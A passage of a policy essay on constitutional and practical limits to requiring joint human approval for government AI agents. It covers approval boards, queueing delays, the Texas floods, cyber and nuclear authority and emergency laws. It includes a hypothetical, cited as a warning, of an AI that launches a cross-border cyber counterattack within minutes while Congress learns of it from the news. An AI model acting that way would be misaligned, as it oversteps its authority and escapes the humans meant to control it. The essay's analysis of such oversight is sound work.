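If a law required a second signature, any AI action without one would fall into the lowest of Jackson's three categories of presidential power in *Youngstown*. The president would then have to show that choosing how to use the system belongs to him alone. *Slaughter* added dismissal to the president's exclusive powers, and Roberts compared it with pardons, vetoes and the recognition of foreign governments. Sotomayor observed that the only case Jackson cited of a president losing in the lowest category was *Humphrey's Executor*, which *Slaughter* overruled. The category remains, however, and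 Roberts cited *Youngstown* as proof that presidents are not all-powerful.

### Eight designs for checking government AI

The ratings below are inferences from these cases, none of which involved AI.

| Design | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approver with for-cause protection | Invalid for a senior officer with executive power; doubtful for an inferior officer | The president must be able to dismiss those who use his power |
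| Key for a member of Congress or the Comptroller General | Invalid | Congress may not execute the laws, directly or through an officer it can remove |
| Committee veto | Invalid | Only a law can cancel an executive act |
| Report-and-wait period | Probably valid | Congress can stop the action only by passing a law |
| Ban that a specific law can lift | Probably valid; less certain for military operations | Both steps are ordinary legislation |
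| Quorum and supermajority rules | Probably valid | They regulate procedure and leave dismissal to the president |
| Funding conditions | Probably valid | Congress controls spending |
| A judge's consent | Probably valid for searches; doubtful for policy or combat | Courts decide disputes about particular people's rights |

### Approvers inside the executive branch

Suppose Congress created a board whose members could be removed only for cause, and barred agencies from running certain AI agents without the board's consent. After *Slaughter*, the removal protection would stand only if the board used no executive power, and it is unsettled whether withholding consent would count as executive power. The board would only stop the government from using its own tools in certain ways. It would not issue rules to companies or citizens or sue anyone, so its power does not obviously fit Roberts's formula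 about private parties.

On the other hand, executing a law includes deciding when and how to act, and a board that can refuse permission shares in that decision. If an AI agent's task is to freeze someone's bank account, the board's consent is a step in government action against a private person. The argument for the board's independence is stronger when it approves a change to a model's training or a test on an internal network.

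The closest ruling, *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), is discouraging for the AI board. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court thought the government was likely to show that the Merit Systems Protection Board exercises considerable executive power. That board hears appeals from federal employees whom an agency has fired or disciplined, so its work is also largely internal to the government. The ruling was provisional, and a fired employee is arguably a private party, but Congress would still be unwise to rely on an AI board's internal role to protect its independence.

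Congress could instead protect a lower-ranking approver from dismissal, such as an official whom a department head appoints. Earlier cases allow this for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. But an inferior officer has a superior, and if the superior can overrule a refusal, the president can obtain approval by instructing or replacing the superior. If nobody can overrule the refusal, the approver starts to look like a senior officer whom the president must be free to dismiss, and the protection is less likely to survive.

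The remaining route is to regulate procedure and let the president dismiss whom he likes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which appeared three days after the ruling, sets out what Congress can still do:

- take back some or all of the powers it has given to agencies;
- abolish or reorganise agencies, or divide their powers among several;
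- require the Senate's consent for more officers, or withhold it from nominees;
- write general procedural rules, of the kind that already govern how agencies make regulations;
- require a quorum, so that an agency cannot act with too few members present;
- require a supermajority vote, which on a board with a bare majority from the president's party gives the minority a veto.

The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules, but warns that such rules may seriously reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or to act at all. A board that supervises an AI agent would create the same risk for every action that needs its approval.

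These rules still constrain the president somewhat even if he can fire every approver, provided the statute fixes the number of approvals. Suppose three of five members must approve and two refuse. Firing those two adds no approvals, and the president then needs all three remaining members. If the statute instead requires a majority of serving members, firing the same two reduces the number he needs from three to two. Even with a fixed number, the remaining members may approve for fear of being fired too, and the president can nominate more compliant replacements.

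A president can also shut a board down by firing enough members to leave it without a quorum, as Shane notes in The Regulatory Review. This is more tempting when the board enforces a law he dislikes than when he needs its consent to do something, because a board without a quorum cannot give consent.

### Keys for Congress and its officers

Under some designs, a government AI agent could not act without a digital key held by an outsider. A member of Congress who held such a key would be helping to execute the law. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement that let a board of nine members of Congress veto decisions of the authority that runs Washington's airports. The Constitution also bars legislators from holding executive office while they sit in Congress.

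Under *Bowsher*, the Comptroller General could not hold a key either, because Congress can remove him. Congress could transfer that power to the president, but he would then be another official the president can fire. His office may still read logs, test systems and report what it finds. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own functions, and it cited an earlier case that counted investigation among them. O'Keefe's proposed research office for Congress is permissible on this ground, since it would only advise.

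A committee veto over each deployment is even harder to defend than the clause in *Chadha*, because a committee is only a fraction of one house. Congress still writes committee-approval clauses into spending laws, and agencies often comply to stay on good terms with the legislators who fund them. Agencies might treat AI clauses the same way, but the check would then work only as long as the administration chose to cooperate.

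### Bans, waiting periods and money

O'Keefe's plan avoids these problems because the ban and each later approval would be ordinary laws, as *Chadha* requires. An official who broke the ban would be acting where Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

The ban would be politically difficult to enact because it needs either the president's signature or two thirds of each house. Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Slaughter* describes a ratchet in which Congress can hand over a power by simple majority, but a president who likes the power will veto any attempt to take it back. A ban will be much harder to enact once an administration has grown used to running an agent freely. An expiry date in each approval law would shift the burden, because the president would need Congress to act to keep the system.

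A report-and-wait rule requires the executive to tell Congress about a planned deployment and wait a fixed period before starting it. The Supreme Court has accepted such rules, and in *Chadha* it distinguished them from the legislative veto it struck down. They are a weak check because the president can veto whatever Congress passes during the wait. In 2019, for example, Trump vetoed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The wait mainly gives legislators, journalists and possible litigants time to react, but it delays every deployment, including those to which nobody objects.

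Funding conditions give Congress more leverage. The Constitution bars the executive from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, so Congress may refuse to pay for an AI system that lacks complete logs or a second signature. Gorsuch calls appropriations the most notable tool Congress still has. Most agencies need new money every year, so a president who vetoes a spending bill over such a condition also loses the funds.

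Congress could not make the money depend on a committee's later approval, because that would be another legislative veto. It also could not use the budget to take over a power that belongs to the president alone, such as pardons. A condition that covers only new purchases would not be enough, because an agency that already licenses a general-purpose model may be able to put it to a dangerous new use at almost no extra cost.

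### A judge's consent

Judges already approve some executive actions in advance. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, and since 1978 a special federal court has approved surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. A law requiring a judge's consent before an AI agent searches private records would extend this practice and would probably be constitutional. Federal judges also hold office for life, so the president could not fire a judge who refused.

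The difficulty grows as the decision becomes less like a judge's ordinary work. Federal courts decide disputes about the rights of particular parties. Deciding whether an agency should adopt a model, or which of two enemy networks it should disable, is a matter of policy or strategy. Congress might try to avoid this problem by seating a judge on an approval panel, as it seated the chief justice on the Sinking Fund Commission. But if Roberts is right about that commission, the president could remove the judge from the panel, and the advantage of life tenure would be lost.

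### Forces under the president's command

How far Congress may bind the commander in chief is also unsettled, and this matters most for Forethought's proposal that several people approve each order to a large autonomous force. The Constitution gives the president command, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces, and to make rules for their government and regulation. Congress can surely refuse to fund a weapon, and the Posse Comitatus Act already limits what soldiers may do at home. A statute requiring two human operators for every large autonomous system could qualify as a rule for governing the forces, but one requiring the president to get a board's approval in the middle of a battle would come much closer to taking command away from him.

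Even the justices who would give Congress the most room accept a limit. Sotomayor wrote in a footnote that the Court could still intervene if a law stopped the president from carrying out his own functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs". In the one modern example of a president winning such a contest, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive disregard a law about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign states. A president who ignored an approval rule in wartime would make the same claim about tactical command. *Youngstown* is the best precedent against that claim, but it concerned steel mills in the United States, not orders to troops abroad.

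The answer would depend largely on who the approvers were. Requiring the agreement of military officers who held the second and third keys would take less power from the president than requiring the agreement of a civilian board or a judge, because the officers would still be in the chain of command and the president could relieve them. The courts may be slow to decide which rules are allowed, because an operation would usually be over before a judge could hear a case about it, and the people with the best claim to sue might not know that an approver had refused.

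## How much time does joint approval cost in a crisis?

Approval by several people can take less time than approval by one. The wait depends on how many people are allowed to respond, how many responses are required, and whether everyone receives the request at the same time.

### The expected wait

Suppose that each approver takes a random time to answer, m minutes on average, and that these times follow an exponential distribution. Most answers then come quickly and a few take very long, and an approver who has been silent for an hour is no closer to answering than when the request arrived. If n people receive the request at the same moment, the first answer takes m/n on average. That leaves n − 1 people, so the second takes a further m/(n − 1), and so on. The expected wait for k approvals out of n is:

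m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + ... + 1/(n − k + 1))

If any three of five approvers must agree, the expected wait is m × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 0.78m. If there are only three approvers and all must agree, it is m × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.83m, because the request has to wait for the slowest.

Some approvers may not be reachable at all. If each is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least k of n is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The table uses p = 0.9 and m = 20 minutes, and its column for long waits assumes that everyone is reachable.

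| Rule | Average wait | With m = 20 minutes | Chance of waiting over an hour | Chance of reaching enough people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | m | 20 min | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 0.2m | 4 min | almost zero | over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.78m | 16 min | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Two of two | 1.5m | 30 min | 10% | 81% |
| Three of three | 1.83m | 37 min | 14% | 72.9% |

A three-of-five panel is faster than one named person because it doesn't have to wait for its two slowest members. But that advantage comes from having spare people. A single decision-maker with four deputies, any of whom could act alone, would need only 4 minutes. Requiring three signatures adds about 12 minutes to that.

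The figures also assume that the request goes to all the approvers at once. In many offices each approver passes the file to the next, so three signatures take 3m, or an hour.

The weakest assumption is that approvers become unreachable independently of one another. An earthquake or a network failure may cut them all off together. If a panel's members are always either all reachable or all unreachable, a three-of-five rule works 90 percent of the time, no better than one person, while a three-of-three rule improves from 72.9 to 90 percent. Choosing approvers who live in different cities and use different communication systems would bring the real figure closer to the one in the table.

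The formula also leaves out the time people spend thinking, asking questions and disagreeing. Two officials who both answer the phone within a minute may still argue for a week. And the formula treats each request as the only one, although a request to an approver with a full inbox has to wait for those ahead of it.

In a crisis, people have to detect the danger, decide what to do, and then carry out the decision. Approval is part of the second stage, and a slow approval matters most when the other two are quick.

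### The Texas floods of July 2025

On 11 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then US secretary of homeland security, ordered that she personally approve every contract or grant above $100,000 in her department. The department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for search teams, call centres and temporary housing after disasters. Early on 4 July, flash floods hit central Texas and killed 138 people.

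Local officials in Kerr County were responsible for the first hours of the flood response. According to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025), the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., but the sheriff did not consider the situation an "all hands on deck" emergency until a family called from a roof at 3:30. At 4:22 a volunteer fire chief asked for a CodeRED alert, which goes to the phones of residents who have signed up. A dispatcher told the chief to stand by for a supervisor's approval. According to the sheriff, a sergeant approved the request one minute later, but the alert took another 40 minutes to go out (Texas Tribune, 2025). Two dispatchers were handling dozens of emergency calls at the time. KSAT (2025) found that some residents of Hunt got their first alert at 5:34, after the water had peaked.

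The sergeant's second signature added one minute that night, so removing it would have done almost nothing for the people in Hunt. More than three hours passed between the official warning and the request for an alert, and at least 40 minutes passed between the approval and the alert.

The federal response went differently. The best record of it is an internal log of spending requests that whistleblowers gave to Congress. The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee analysed the log in a report published in early 2026. Two CNN reports, *FEMA’s response to Texas flood slowed by Noem’s cost controls* (Cohen and Williams) and *FEMA search and rescue teams take days to reach Texas after flooding* (Todd and Williams), add the movements of the search teams.

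| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 3 | FEMA's request to renew a call-centre contract goes to the department |
| Friday 4 | The flood strikes; rescuers find the last survivors |
| Sunday 6 | President Trump approves a major disaster declaration |
| Monday 7 | Noem approves money for search-and-rescue teams; crews from Missouri and Colorado leave |
| Tuesday 8 | Crews from Nevada, Arizona and Indiana leave; the Missouri crew arrives |
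| Thursday 10 | Noem approves the call-centre contract |
| Friday 11 | The Nevada crew begins searching |

FEMA officials told CNN that they would once have moved such teams towards a disaster before anyone asked for them, but now had to wait for Noem's approval. In February 2025, before her rule existed, FEMA sent teams to floods in Kentucky and neighbouring states within 12 hours.

The department denied that the rule had slowed anything and, according to Colorado Politics (2025), called CNN's story a "FAKE NEWS LIE". A spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, told CNN that Noem had not needed to authorise FEMA's teams at first because the department was using its other rescuers, and that Noem approved FEMA's requests as the need arose. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, rescued more than 230 people. Noem said on television that the claims of delay were "absolutely false" and came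 from people who would not give their names. Spokespeople for two of the search teams also said that deploying a few days after a storm was not unusual.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with the documents. McLaughlin said in August that Noem reviewed every contract within 24 hours, but Noem's order gave her at least five days, and the call-centre request took seven. After Ken Pagurek, who led FEMA's search-and-rescue work, resigned that month, TribLive quoted a spokesperson ridiculing him for leaving over "our refusal to hastily approve a six-figure deployment contract". The remark reads more like a defence of the delay than a denial of it. David Richardson, the acting head of FEMA, defended the response before Congress in July 2025. He said in ABC News' *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem’s downfall, deadly Texas flooding*, published in September 2026, that he eventually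 "overrode DHS headquarters and sent the support anyhow". He still denied that FEMA had withheld essential help, and said that one of its teams was already in Denton, Texas.

However, the 72 hours that critics cite run from the start of the flood to Noem's approval on Monday, so they include time before FEMA asked for her approval. The minority staff give no date for FEMA's request for search teams, so the time Noem took to approve it is unknown. FEMA may have taken a day or more to decide what to ask for.

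The delay is also unlikely to have caused deaths. No one was found alive after Friday. The Nevada crew needed three days to drive to Texas, set up camp and start work, so it would have reached the river too late even if Noem had signed at dawn on 4 July. Only teams already near the river could have helped, and FEMA would have had to send them based on a forecast. Representative Scott Perry, a Republican, objected that FEMA cannot do this for every flood warning, Kiowa County Press reported. But officials could not know that weekend that there were no more survivors to find, and another flood might leave people trapped for days.

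The call centre provides stronger evidence of harm. In a memo signed on 10 July and obtained by NPR, Richardson wrote that the contract had been on hold since 5 July and was needed immediately, and acknowledged that most calls were going unanswered. E&E News, drawing on a study by Congress's audit office, reported that FEMA missed 58 percent of about 80,000 calls over nine days. The approval rule cannot explain all the missed calls, because FEMA also missed 47 percent during the hurricanes of 2017. But it was then receiving about 75,000 calls a day, more than eight times as many as after the Texas floods.

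### What a queue does to one approver

The Texas case is a poor test of joint approval in one respect, because the rule required only one person's signature at the top. But that signature was the last of several. Requests went first to FEMA's leadership and then to the department's headquarters, and the older checks on large projects still applied. The waiting-time formula does not account for this kind of slow, sequential approval.

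The volume of requests slowed approval further. The minority staff counted 1,062 FEMA requests, or about 12 a day, in a log covering June to 8 September. By 8 September, Noem had approved roughly 13 percent of them. The approved requests had waited three weeks on average, and those for the Texas floods had waited 12 days. Because most requests were still pending, the average wait for all requests was probably longer.

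Approval delay rises sharply as an approver's workload nears her capacity. In a standard queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of a per day, and one person can clear an average of c per day, with exponentially distributed review times. When c is greater than a, each request takes an average of 1/(c − a) days, including both waiting and review. If twelve requests arrive each day, that average is a third of a day for an approver who can clear fifteen and a full day for one who can clear thirteen. If she can clear only twelve, the backlog grows without limit. Adding a second mandatory approver who receives the same requests would increase the delay, while sending fewer requests to the first would reduce it a great deal.

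The dollar threshold for review largely determines how many requests there are. At the start of Trump's second term, DHS headquarters reviewed only contracts and grants above $25 million. The Washington Post's *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary* found that about 1 percent of the department's contracts exceeded that amount, whereas 31 percent exceeded $100,000, the threshold Noem set. Her rule therefore multiplied the number of contracts needing top-level approval by about thirty. It also gave staff a reason to keep contracts below the threshold, and one agency signed a contract for $99,999.99.

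Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, cancelled the rule in April 2026, when $2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money was waiting for approval, according to the Associated Press's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). If a government required two signatures for every consequential act of an AI agent, a similar queue could form much faster, because an agent can make any number of requests at any hour.

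### Cyber operations before and after 2018

Offensive cyber operations had to go through a process closer to true joint approval under Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in October 2012. The directive was secret until June 2013, when the Guardian published the text leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor.

The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Departments raised objections in a working group run by White House staff, and unresolved disputes could go up to a committee of deputy secretaries and then to one of cabinet members. The defense secretary could act against an imminent threat or an attack under way without waiting for the president if the action was defensive, non-lethal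 and unlikely to have significant consequences.

Getting other agencies to agree was often the slow part. In 2016 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, planned an operation called Glowing Symphony against the Islamic State's online propaganda. Some of the files were on servers in allied and other countries. Officials disagreed over whether to warn those governments first, and the operation did not begin until November. Ash Carter, defense secretary at the time, complained in *A Lasting Defeat* (2017) that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block useful cyber operations for fear of losing a source of information. But he also wrote that Cyber Command had never produced any really effective cyber weapons against the group. Faster approval would have solved the delays but not the lack of effective weapons.

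President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which his administration kept classified. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a March 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Officials had told reporters in 2018 that the military no longer had to take each operation through the full White House process if it fell short of a use of force, or would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm.

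Officials said the change gave them more freedom. John Bolton, the national security adviser, said in September 2018 that "our hands are not tied as they were in the Obama administration". On the day of the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political propaganda. General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that his forces had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

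These statements are weak evidence about time. They come from people who wanted the new authority, and the government has published no figures for how long an approval took under either system. Three other changes in 2018 would have increased the number of operations even under the old directive. Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May, its 133 teams reached full strength that month, and in August Congress passed a law that removed doubts about whether the command could operate secretly outside war zones.

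Preparing an attack can also take longer than deciding to launch it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump approved a cyber attack on a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to track oil tankers. Cyber Command carried it out within hours, but officials told reporters that the work behind it had taken weeks or months. Specialists have to find a way into a network and keep it open before anyone can order an attack. If a panel reviewed the plan during that period, before the crisis came, its review would not delay the attack.

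The old process gave the State Department a chance to warn of damage to an alliance, or an intelligence agency a chance to explain that an attack would expose its own access to the same network. Those objections may be correct even when they take time. Delegation did not remove them, but it let the military settle more cases itself.

### Nuclear launch

The United States can decide to use nuclear weapons quickly. The president can order their use without anyone's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's short guide to nuclear command. The defense secretary and the generals may advise but cannot veto the order.

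The officers and their keys are real, but they belong to the stage of carrying out the order. The usual estimates, many of which come from the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, run roughly as follows for an attack with land-based missiles:

- minute 0: an enemy launches missiles that will arrive in about 30 minutes, or in half that time if they come from a submarine near the coast;
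- the first few minutes: satellites detect the launch, radars look for the missiles and officers judge whether the warning is genuine;
- the next several minutes: the president hears the options and chooses, probably in less than ten minutes;
- about 5 minutes after the order: land-based missiles leave their silos;
- about 15 minutes after the order: submarines fire theirs.

During the last two steps, officers check codes to confirm that the order came from the president, but they do not review whether it was wise. In a squadron of land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each are linked together, and Blair wrote that the launch orders of any two crews are enough to fire all the squadron's missiles. Under this two-of-five rule, it takes four crews to block a launch, so three could refuse without stopping it. The designers wanted to prevent a rogue crew from starting a war, while ensuring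 that missiles could still be launched if a few crews were dead or disobedient.

A military officer must refuse a clearly illegal order, but it is unclear how refusing an order to use nuclear weapons would work. General Robert Kehler, who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have raised questions about an order he thought illegal. When asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

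A serious mistake could arise before the president was involved. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, one night that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. About a minute before he planned to phone Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. Historians disagree about whether this happened in 1979 or 1980. The error was in the warning computers, and comparing independent sensors exposed it. A second person with a veto would have seen the same false warning.

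The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman have proposed a limited form of joint approval. Before the president could use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was authentic and the attorney general that it was legal. The rule would not apply to a response to an attack already under way. If each official took an average of five minutes to answer, getting both answers would take an average of 7.5 minutes, with about a one-in-four chance of exceeding ten, even if both officials were reachable. That would use up most of the time a president has when missiles are in the air. A wait of 7.5 minutes, or of a day, does much less harm when the president is choosing the moment. Surprise may be a reason to hurry in some cases, such as an attempt to destroy weapons that an enemy is about to fire, as critics of the proposal have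 argued.

The distinction applies to AI agents too. If an enemy or a flood determines when the government must act, it cannot recover the time each approval takes. If the government chooses when to act, it can usually begin the approval earlier.

### Action at machine speed

Some actions may leave no time for even one approval. Rozenshtein imagines an American AI responding to a probe of the power grid. It detects the intruder within 30 milliseconds and estimates a 99.7 percent probability that the probe is reconnaissance for a later attack. In less than a second, it rejects monitoring as insufficient and blocking as only temporary, and chooses to attack the foreign military's command systems. Within three minutes, it has disabled air defences, disrupted communications and destabilised power grids in the other country. Congressional leaders learn of the attack from CNN later that day. Rozenshtein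 presents the scenario as a warning about oversight and does not recommend the design.

Even a very alert panel could not have decided as fast as the AI in this story. If each member answered in two minutes on average, getting three of five answers would take 94 seconds, more than ninety times as long as the AI took. But speed is not always necessary. In this example, the intruder was gathering information for a future attack, and the power was still on. Blocking the probe, even temporarily, would have given officials time to decide whether to strike another country's air defences.

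Where speed really is necessary, people can still control the action by approving the rules in advance. A panel that has weeks to debate a rule can hear objections from diplomats and lawyers, and the agent then applies the rule without waiting. The delay comes before the crisis. Such a rule would have to settle at least:

- what evidence allows the agent to act, and from how many independent sensors;
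- which actions it may take, and for how long;
- which targets it may never touch;
- when the permission expires;
- who can suspend it at once.

The military already decides in advance how some weapons may be used. Crews of many warships can set the Phalanx gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor might have only seconds to react. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. It exempts certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks if they do not select people as targets. The approvals cover the weapon and its permitted uses rather than each shot. Emergency statutes can similarly give officials powers in advance that take effect when an emergency is declared.

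Advance approval can be dangerous if its conditions are loose. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative because a telephone line had failed. Eisenhower could not have foreseen every situation in which a frightened officer might think the rule applied.

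An AI agent may apply a rule many more times than a general does, so small error rates matter. Rozenshtein notes that automated systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. If 99.7 percent of a billion such decisions were right, three million would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for blocked connections, which staff can restore, but it would be intolerable for counterattacks, because even a thousand would include about three based on mistaken judgements. The rules approved in advance should therefore give an agent wide freedom to isolate a machine or close a connection, and much less freedom to damage someone else's property.

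If three of five officials must approve the conditions under which an AI agent may counterattack, but one technician or minister can edit those conditions, that person can bypass the panel. Any change that widens what the agent may do should therefore need as many signatures as the original rule. A change that only narrows it could take effect on one signature, because stopping an agent in a crisis may be as urgent as letting it act.

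## How do emergency laws allow action first and checks later?

Emergency laws usually let an official act first and face checks later. The official declares an emergency, which activates powers the legislature has already written into law. The official then reports to the legislature, and the powers end on a set date unless someone renews them. This spares the executive from waiting for joint approval when delay would do the most harm. How well the later checks work depends largely on who has to act to end an emergency.

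### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the bank closures of 1933. Congress responded with the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which switched off the powers that rested on those declarations and set rules for new ones:

- Section 201 lets the president declare an emergency, but he must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it.
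- Section 301 makes him name the statutes he intends to use before he uses them.
- Section 202(a) ends the emergency when he proclaims its end or when Congress enacts a joint resolution, which he can veto like any other bill.
- Section 202(b) tells each house to "meet to consider a vote" on ending it every six months.
- Section 202(c) speeds up that vote. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution and the house has three more to vote, unless the house decides otherwise.
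- Section 202(d) ends the emergency on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days before.
- Section 401 requires him to keep a file of significant orders and to report to Congress what the emergency costs in each six-month period.

The Act does not define an emergency, and a declaration carries no powers of its own. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the powers come from many other laws, which cover matters as minor as dumping garbage at sea.

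Two of the checks are weaker than they look. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a guide to the voting procedures, both houses treat voting at the six-month review as optional. The president alone can prevent the yearly expiry by publishing a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that the emergency was last renewed in November 2025. The same list shows that another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the president still renewed it.

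The Preamble puts the number of emergencies in force at 48. Little (2025) gives about 40 for the start of President Trump's second term in January 2025. A New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents since 1981 had declared about seven per four-year term, and that Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term. These totals overstate how unusually the country is governed, because many of the emergencies only keep sanctions on foreign governments, traffickers or weapons dealers. Presidents run these long-term policies under a law meant for sudden events.

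### Two thirds of Congress to end an emergency

The original Act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's approval. Two years after *Chadha* ruled out such legislative vetoes, Congress replaced this one with a joint resolution. A president will normally veto a resolution to end his own emergency, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member votes, he can keep the emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

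Trump's border wall shows the difference this makes. In early 2019 Congress gave him $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. On 15 February he declared an emergency, which let him use a statute on military construction, and the Pentagon later moved $3.6 billion under it. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59–41, with twelve Republicans voting in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. Both houses tried again in September and failed in the same way. Under the 1976 text, the emergency would have ended within a month, but it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

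Congress has ended one emergency by law. In April 2023 Biden signed a resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency. He had opposed the resolution but had planned to end the emergency a month later.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

Most current emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, a president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the act to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, taxed imports from almost every country, and changed the rates quickly. One tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 to 84 percent and, a day later, to 125 percent.

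In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that governments regulate many things without taxing them, and that the administration could not name one statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Other trade laws mention duties expressly and limit them. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports and that a court had interpreted the same words to include tariffs two years before Congress used them in IEEPA.

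The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the six justices disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a power of vast economic or political importance. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it and refused to relax it for emergency statutes. Roberts repeated Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that on the government's theory only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the part of the opinion that relies on the doctrine does not bind lower courts.

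The case was a real check on the president, but the ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs, and lower courts had let him keep collecting them during the appeals. By then, the government had taken in over $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Unlike the open-ended power the president had been using, that law limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days.

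The Court ruled on which powers an emergency declaration makes available, not on whether drugs or trade deficits were emergencies. The administration argued that no court could review a declaration at all. A government AI agent could still freeze foreign-owned accounts within minutes of a declaration, because IEEPA expressly authorizes blocking transactions.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress set stricter rules for combat in the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), passed over President Nixon's veto. Section 2 states that the president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or after an attack on the United States or its forces. Section 3 requires him to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". Under section 4, he must report in writing within 48 hours, giving his reasons, his legal authority and the likely scope and length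 of the fighting.

Section 5(b) then gives the President 60 days from the day he reports or the day his report was due, whichever comes first. He must end the operation when they run out unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He may take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need them to withdraw safely. An unauthorised operation can therefore last 62 days, or 92 at most. Under Section 8, Congress does not consent to an operation merely by funding it.

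Section 5(c) also lets the two houses order a withdrawal at any time without the president's signature, but it is probably invalid under *Chadha*. Members can still introduce a joint resolution requiring withdrawal at any time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*. The president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end American support for the war in Yemen.

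If Congress does nothing, a national emergency can go on for decades, but a military operation is supposed to end in about two months under the War Powers Resolution. Presidents have avoided this limit mainly by disputing that the two-month period has begun. American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and the legislators who sued to enforce the Resolution lost, as the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* records. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. In late 2025 the Trump administration made much the same argument to Congress about its drone strikes on boats near Venezuela, which were launched from too far away for anyone on board to shoot back at Americans.

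This argument would exempt autonomous forces from the Resolution almost entirely, because a swarm of weapons directed by an AI agent puts no American soldier at risk, however much damage it does. The Resolution's text also gives little basis for covering them, since section 8 explains the "introduction" of forces partly in terms of assigning "members" of the armed forces. Congress could close this gap by starting the Resolution's clock when American weapons cause death or destruction, whether or not people operate them at the scene.

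### Three theories of emergency power

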